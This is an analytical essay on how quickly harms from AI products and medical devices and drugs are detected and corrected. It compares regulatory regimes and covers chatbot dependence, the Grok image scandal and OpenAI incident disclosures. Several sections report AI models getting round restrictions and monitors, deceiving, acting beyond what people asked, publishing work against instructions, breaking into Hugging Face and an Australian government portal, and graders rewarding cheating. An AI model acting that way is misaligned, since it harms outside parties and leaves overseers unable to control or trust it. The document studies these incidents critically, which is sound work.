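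By then at least two teenagers who had confided in chatbots had died by suicide. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and encouraged his plans for suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The version OpenAI restored at the end of April was presumably close to the one he had been using.

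On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that tests of single exchanges would miss. It introduced parental controls in September. In October it reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million people. Many of them would have been in distress even without ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure harm that the product caused.

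OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental health. It promised to add emotional reliance to its standard tests before future launches, 14 months after raising the subject in its own report. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. That month Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families. OpenAI was still announcing new protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026.

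These measures may well have helped, but published measurements cover only the models' answers, not the effects on users. If the August 2024 report counts as the first credible sign of emotional dependence, the correction lag for that harm is over two years and still growing.

### Why the gradual harm took longer

OpenAI could fix the sycophantic update by restoring the previous version, but it could not remove the risk of dependence that way, because no earlier version of ChatGPT was known to be free of it. Users' attachment to a model also made it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Collingridge's dilemma usually describes technologies that become entrenched over decades, but GPT-4o became entrenched in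 a little over a year.

Gradual harms are also harder to detect in users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search users' responses to ChatGPT for signs of misbehaviour. This should work well for faults that surprise or annoy users. But someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may be pleased with every answer, and any evidence of harm may be spread over months of conversations. That person looks like a loyal customer in the company's statistics, as Meta's heaviest users did.

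A suicide can have many causes, so one death proves little about a product used by hundreds of millions of people. ChatGPT also opened to almost everyone at once, so researchers have no comparison group like the colleges that did not yet have Facebook when others did.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to make them appear partly undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That is an average of about 270,000 images a day. X limited image editing through Grok to paying subscribers on 9 January, and said on 14 January that it would block such edits of real people for all users.

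X took about three weeks to respond, much longer than OpenAI took with the sycophantic update, although the fault was at least as visible. The news site 404 Media had already reported in May 2025 that people were using Grok to undress women in photographs on X, so the restrictions came about eight months after the first credible sign of the problem. In early February, after the restrictions, Reuters journalists found that Grok still often made sexualised images for them, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

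A visible harm can therefore persist if the people it hurts are not the ones using the product. Users who asked for these images had no reason to complain. The women in the photographs had no control over Grok, and some may not have used X. Pressure came largely from governments. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. Later restrictions could not remove copies that people had already saved.

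An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. It came almost 11 months after X's restrictions, but it applies to every provider in the EU, including those unwilling to act voluntarily. The ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

### A model that misbehaved inside OpenAI

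In 2026 OpenAI found a different set of faults in a model it had not released to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July, describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. A limited number of people inside the company were using it under monitoring. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

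The model often looked for a way around restrictions, where earlier models usually stopped. Each of its steps could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's tests, designed for shorter tasks, had missed this. In one case the model published work outside the company despite instructions to share it only internally. Staff quickly took the post down, but other people had already seen it, and several later entries in a public programming contest built on the work. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but OpenAI could not undo the disclosure.

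OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can halt it. When staff replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious case of the model bypassing the safeguards.

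OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment. Only a small group used the model, as in the GPT-3 pilots, so the episode supports staged release more than early public release. OpenAI did not say when it paused access or how many sessions went wrong, so outsiders cannot work out how quickly it found and responded to the problem.

In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praises the company for the pause and for describing it in detail. He objects that better monitoring and memory do not fix the underlying problem if the model would still bypass its instructions to finish a task. This seems right, and it matters more for more capable models, which might also bypass the monitor.

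OpenAI was watching this model far more closely than some of its others. In the same month, it disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says it then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until 28 August. The company has also accepted a 20% increase in computing for its new safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

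### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had already reported the decision (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking with them. It was also supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Greater independence makes both faults more dangerous because nobody may be watching when they occur.

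The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had come out less than a month earlier. OpenAI had described it as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. The next version did worse, which is evidence against assuming that each system will be safer than the last.

OpenAI's view of GPT-6 Astra was also open to question. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The institute found this concerning, although it noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation. The company and the institute ran different tests, so both results could be correct. But a release decision based only on the company's tests would not take the institute's worse result into account.

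Jackson (2026) reports the institute's findings in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. He gives OpenAI credit for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI has a financial reason to keep the best model on the market, and a competitor might take advantage of the delay. Some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also doubts that a company whose agents have repeatedly attacked outside organisations deserves blind trust. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

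Several academics made similar points in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not prove that the fault is gone. This is a concern here because OpenAI planned to keep building on the same underlying model. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the cancellation to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the information released so far did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

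OpenAI found the problem first and could act on it immediately, which is the best argument for leaving the decision with the company. A regulator would need people able to run and interpret the same tests, and might block safe models as well as dangerous ones. But these are mainly reasons to keep the company's tests, not to let it make the final decision. A regulator could have a veto and still rely heavily on the developer's evidence, as drug regulators do. It would also see results from several companies, whereas the public can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than models already on sale.

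The cancellation seems to have delayed users' access to better models only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, a few weeks after the planned launch of the cancelled version.

### What the restriction on Mythos achieved

Anthropic tried a more gradual form of restraint in April 2026, when it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software first. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days after that, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

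Defenders benefited from the nine weeks. Two weeks after the restricted release began, Mozilla shipped a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 security flaws Mythos Preview had helped to find. But when Anthropic announced the programme, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and users then have to install the repair. Nine weeks was enough for a well-staffed project like Firefox, but probably too short for many projects that depend on a few volunteers.

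In June, an outside review by the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. Exploiting flaws is mostly useful to attackers, while defenders need to find them. If the review is right, there is better evidence that the restriction kept a dangerous tool from attackers than that it gave defenders a large advantage. *The Oracle's Gambit* would also expect a restricted release to matter most after a large jump in ability like this one, though nobody can count the attacks that would have happened without the restriction.

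OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra was much shorter. In August the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In early September, OpenAI gave the model to selected organisations and promised it to paying subscribers within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

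A few days is too short to repair much software. OpenAI's main protection was to restrict access to the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers after the general release.

A restricted release also tests only for the harms that its participants are likely to encounter. Security specialists are unusual users, and their experience can reveal a lot about hacking but hardly anything about how a lonely teenager might come to rely on the model.

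### OpenAI's published incidents

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up a public page for actions its models had taken without their developers' authorisation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases by 16 October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. During a test on 26 June, for example, a model used someone else's cryptocurrency to make a purchase, which OpenAI discovered in September.

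In another case in June, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. A second model, which was grading the work, did not consistently mark this as wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that such graders can reward successful cheating and so make it more likely. If he is right, slow detection during training is worse than it looks, because the model may be learning from the misbehaviour until somebody notices.

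The most recent of the 19 cases happened on 6 October, and OpenAI published it within ten days. By then OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all of its evaluation runs and to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The company seems to be finding some problems sooner, though one case can't establish a trend.

OpenAI decided to publish more after pressure from outside. Independent researchers had reported that its agents were misbehaving on the public internet, and OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple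 cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other organisations will generally take longer, so outsiders have no firm deadline for the incidents most likely to affect them.

The law requires developers to report some incidents, but mostly not to the public. The EU's code of practice for AI gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that these reports go to the authorities, and that the code may not cover misbehaviour that causes no breach or measurable harm, such as agents filling a disused wiki with their own posts. Such cases could still be useful early warnings.

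### The Medicare breach

The breach of an Australian government portal is the best-documented of these incidents, because the government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June 2026. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

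OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed it until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the security flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

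| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not know | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI knows, Australia does not | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The government has been told, the public has not | 10 to 24 September | 14 |

Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The article dates the breach to 18 July, which conflicts with the published documents. A five-day deadline like the EU's would have required a report by 17 August. The Australian government was also slow. Its security agencies had not detected the intrusion, and it took another two weeks to tell the public.

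The direct harm was small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and officials described the data as not particularly sensitive. They closed the portal and moved its contents to more secure systems. But OpenAI knew of a flaw in a government website for at least four weeks before the government did, and anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it.

### The cases nobody has published

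By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved unexpectedly, according to an Axios report quoted in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). Many may turn out to be trivial, but OpenAI's 19 cases are still a small selection that the company made itself. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an outside catalogue, lists 44 cases from several sources in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue is a useful check, but it can include only incidents that somebody has documented.

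A fair comparison between OpenAI and other developers would require knowing how many tasks each company's agents performed and how many of those tasks were reviewed. OpenAI's figure of billions of runs is too vague for this. If 19 serious cases were the only ones in a billion runs, the rate would be extremely low, but nobody knows how many the review missed.

Usage totals would also leave out some of the people at risk. Hugging Face and Services Australia were not using the models that broke into their systems, and the women in Grok's images had not asked for them. Unlike the organisers of a gene therapy trial, AI developers generally do not need outside approval to test a model that could reach the internet. OpenAI now blocks its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, according to Forlini. This should protect outsiders better than any promise of quicker disclosure.

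## Studies that compare strict and permissive approval

Gene therapies, robotaxis and chatbots differ in so many ways that comparing their histories cannot show how much the approval rules mattered. Studies of medical devices and medicines provide better evidence, because regulators have judged hundreds of fairly similar products by standards that varied between countries and over time.

### Devices that reached Europe first

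Until 2021, a company could sell a medical device in the EU if it performed "as intended" and was likely to be safe, as Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016) explains. The company did not have to prove that the device helped patients, even if the device was high-risk or the first of its kind. The American FDA required clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness for the riskiest new devices.

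Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that gained EU approval between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. They found alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjusting for time, medical field, approval route and company size, they found that a device approved first in the EU was 2.9 times as likely to have its first alert or recall at any given point after approval (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide because so few of the devices approved first in the United States had alerts or recalls, but even the low end is a meaningful difference.

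A cruder comparison within the United States gives the opposite result. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* covers devices from 2008 to 2017. Over nine years, 32.0% of devices that went through premarket approval, the strictest route, had a recall, compared with 12.6% of those that went through the 510(k) route, in which a company mainly has to show that its device resembles one already on sale. Strict testing is unlikely to have made the devices more dangerous. The FDA sends the riskiest devices through the strictest route, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the risk of the devices. Hwang and colleagues reduced this problem, but could not remove it, by comparing similar kinds of device across two regimes. Companies may have taken their weakest designs to Europe because they expected the FDA to refuse them. That would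 still be an effect of the rules, but it would mean that strict approval kept bad devices out rather than making devices better.

Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 103 had no American approval, and Hwang and colleagues accounted for this in their model. They counted alerts and recalls, not injuries, and an alert can concern anything from a small fault to a death. Their European count may also be too low. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes researchers who asked manufacturers about 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain and got the information from only four manufacturers.

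The two regimes also depended on each other. Hwang said in TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* that European doctors hardly used some newly approved devices until American trial results came out, so fewer Europeans were exposed to untested devices than the approval dates suggest. The FDA could presumably see how a device had performed in Europe before deciding whether to approve it. The study therefore does not show how either regime would perform without the other.

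American patients waited longer for devices because of the extra testing. For devices approved in both the United States and Europe, the median gap was one month for those that took the 510(k) route and 36.3 months for those that needed a new premarket approval. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found a gap of three to seven years for a group of 27 heart devices, only seven of which had American approval. Some of the other 20 were probably poor products and some would probably have helped people, but neither study measured how many patients gained or lost from the delay.

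### Europe's stricter rules since 2021

The EU tightened its rules after a scandal over breast implants that a French company had filled with industrial silicone. Its Medical Device Regulation, mandatory since May 2021, requires more clinical evidence and closer monitoring after sale. Nobody seems to have repeated Hwang and colleagues' comparison for devices approved since then. A simple before-and-after study would be difficult because the EU has let many older devices stay on sale under their previous certificates until 2027 or 2028. The European Commission (2025) says it extended these deadlines repeatedly to reduce the risk of shortages.

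*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports that medical device certification now takes a median of about 19 to 22 months. It finds good evidence of what the regulation requires but much weaker evidence of its effects on patients. According to a UK government memorandum, the European Commission's evaluation indicates that the rules are making devices safer but have drawbacks. The Commission proposed simpler procedures in December 2025, and binding time limits for assessments will apply from February 2027.

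Gandjour (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, examined whether the regulation saves lives on balance in Germany. Official reports attribute about 17 deaths a year to devices, but many cases go unreported, so he assumed a true figure of 300 to 2,500. If the regulation prevents three-quarters of those deaths, it saves 225 to 1,875 lives a year. He also estimated that modern devices prevent about 19,000 deaths a year and assumed that the regulation drives 15% of them off the market. After allowing for substitutes, this would cause about 535 extra deaths a year, plus a one-off 700 to 2,400 from certification delays. His simulation gave a 28% chance that permanent withdrawals cause more deaths than the regulation prevents.

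These are scenarios, and nobody has observed the three-quarters reduction. If the official count of 17 deaths were right, the rules would do far more harm than good. The paper's figures also don't quite agree. Its abstract puts the worst case for withdrawals at 1,884 deaths a year and its main text at 1,589, while its formula gives about 1,810. But Gandjour measures both the harm and the benefit of caution in lives, which few studies attempt.

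*Recent regulatory developments in EU Medical Device Regulation* reports that the United States has overtaken the EU in successful approvals of new devices. If more companies now launch in America first, researchers may be able to run a better test by checking whether the higher rate of recalls has moved there too.

### Harms that emerge after drug approval

Downing and colleagues (2017) studied how often new problems emerge with medicines that have already passed strict tests. They took all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017. According to Fricker, who reported the results for the cancer news service ecancer, the FDA took 123 safety actions: 61 boxed warnings (its most prominent kind), 59 public safety communications and three withdrawals. Within ten years of approval, 30.8% of the medicines had at least one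 action, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years.

The 4.2 years run from approval to FDA action, so they don't quite measure how long it took to detect harm. Volunteers had already taken the drug in trials before approval, and the FDA may have acted long after the first credible sign of harm.

Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common*. Trials this small and short usually miss harms that are rare or slow to appear, as some of the gene therapy trials did. A company would have to give a drug to about 15,000 people to be 95% sure of seeing a harm that affects one in 5,000.

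Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* reports that medicines reviewed in under 200 days had significantly fewer safety events, while those approved close to the FDA's deadline had more. The amount of evidence probably matters more than the length of the review, since a quick decision may just mean that the evidence was clear, and a late one may mean that reviewers still had doubts when time ran out.

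All 222 medicines in Downing and colleagues' study had passed the FDA's tests, so the study has no permissive regime to compare them with and can't show how many dangerous drugs the tests kept out. Its results therefore don't prove that strict approval fails, although they are sometimes taken as proof of that. Only three of the medicines had to leave the market for safety reasons, which is fairly reassuring.

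Accelerated approval is a more permissive route within the same system. The FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, and usually requires the company to confirm the benefit later. Downing and colleagues found more safety events among drugs approved this way. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* examines 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them (69.2%), after a median of 2.2 years.

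That is more than twice Downing and colleagues' 30.8%, but it includes new entries in the ordinary list of warnings and precautions, which Downing and colleagues did not count and which 33 of the 36 drugs had. Only six drugs got a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. Safety actions were somewhat more common among drugs whose benefit was later confirmed (79%) than among those withdrawn (55%), though the difference could be due to chance. Doctors have longer to notice the side effects of drugs that stay in use, so a drug can have a long list of warnings because it worked well enough to stay on the market. For someone with a fatal cancer, getting a treatment earlier may well be worth it even if some of its side effects are unknown.

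### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Safety alerts and recalls are evidence of harmful products that regulators let through. Hansen and Tickner studied the opposite mistake, restricting something harmless, in a 2013 review of 88 alleged false alarms for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, but most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. To judge each case, they consulted international scientific panels first, then national agencies, then published studies. They sorted the cases as follows.

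| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Excluding the unsettled cases and those where the dispute was about something else leaves 32, of which four, or one in eight, were false alarms. Critics had picked the cases, so this is not an error rate for precautionary regulation. Cox found that the other 28 had been classed as "real" risks using questionable criteria, one of which was treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts.

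The four confirmed cases are a poor guide to what happens when a regulator withholds a technology, because that happened in only one of them, food irradiation. Saccharin only had to carry a warning label. After a blight in 1970, the US agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize. In 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the entire population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and reached 40 million people before it stopped because of a rare nerve disease. The government meant the program as a precaution, but in practice it was a rushed mass release. In the irradiation case, the FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no further foods until the 1980s. One estimate was that irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year, although many shoppers did not want irradiated food.

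The most important objection is that Hansen and Tickner's method misses most of the benefits people lose through delay. A case enters the list only if somebody complained about it in print, so products that firms never pursued are missing. The three-year American wait for some heart devices wouldn't count either, because the FDA was asking for evidence, not declaring a risk that later proved imaginary. Hansen and Tickner accept that a full account of a mistaken rule would have to include the alternatives people could have used, but they don't attempt one.

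The agency sees the opposite bias. Its chapter *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* argues that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of failing to act are spread out and appear later. Both sides seem to be right about different costs, since a company can tell legislators what it spends on compliance but nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a device.

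### Whether the results apply to software

Software is easier to correct than medicine. A faulty implant may have to be left in the patient or removed by surgery. In Downing and colleagues' study, 120 of the FDA's 123 safety actions were warnings or messages, which work only if doctors and patients heed them. A software company can change the product itself for every user within days, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. Delays in correcting medical products therefore probably overstate how long a software fix needs to take, at least when the company knows what to fix.

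Evidence about software also goes out of date when the software changes, whereas a drug approved in 2005 still contained the same molecule in 2017. Regulators could try to apply evidence about one version to the next, as the FDA's 510(k) route does for devices, but the new version may have the same faults. Gandjour cites an American study of devices approved on the basis of their similarity to an earlier product. A new device was 6.4 times as likely to have a recall of the most serious kind if the earlier product had had one.

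Fast adoption can reveal immediate harms sooner, but it also exposes more people to delayed harms before anyone notices them. Suppose a product immediately injures one in 10,000 users, and someone recognises the pattern after ten cases. A drug that gains 25,000 patients a year would take about four years to produce those cases, while an app that gains a million users a week would take less than a day. If the injury instead takes two years to appear, 50,000 people will have started the drug before the first case, and about 104 million will have started using the app.

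Software's effects on particular people are also harder to trace. Prescriptions and hospital records show which patient received which drug or implant, yet even with these records, Gandjour cites an estimate that Australians officially report only about 0.5% of adverse events with devices. A software company may record every button a user presses without knowing anything about that person's health, and there is usually no doctor to notice a change. A low number of reported harms is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for software than for medicine.

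Medical software offers the nearest equivalent to Hwang and colleagues' comparison. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* describes three AI programs that read chest X-rays. They had approval in Europe to detect 124, 10 and 15 findings respectively, but FDA clearance for only 5, 2 and 1. Hospitals know which patients they scanned, so researchers could compare missed diagnoses and false alarms under the two regimes, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

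*Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* surveyed 35 makers of medical software. Six of the 26 that had planned a launch had cancelled one because of the EU's new rules, and eight of the 23 that had ever had more than one product had dropped at least one. The sample is small, companies have a reason to complain, and the survey does not show whether the lost products were any good. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* reasonably argues that slowing improvements could itself make patients less safe.

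The medical results are most likely to apply to software that does a defined job. A regulator can test whether a program finds tumours on an X-ray, and can require the maker to improve it. Designing a test is much harder for a chatbot that the same person uses for homework, medical advice and company. Strict approval of such a product could cause the delays seen with medical devices without the same reduction in recalls, unless someone first works out which tests the product must pass.
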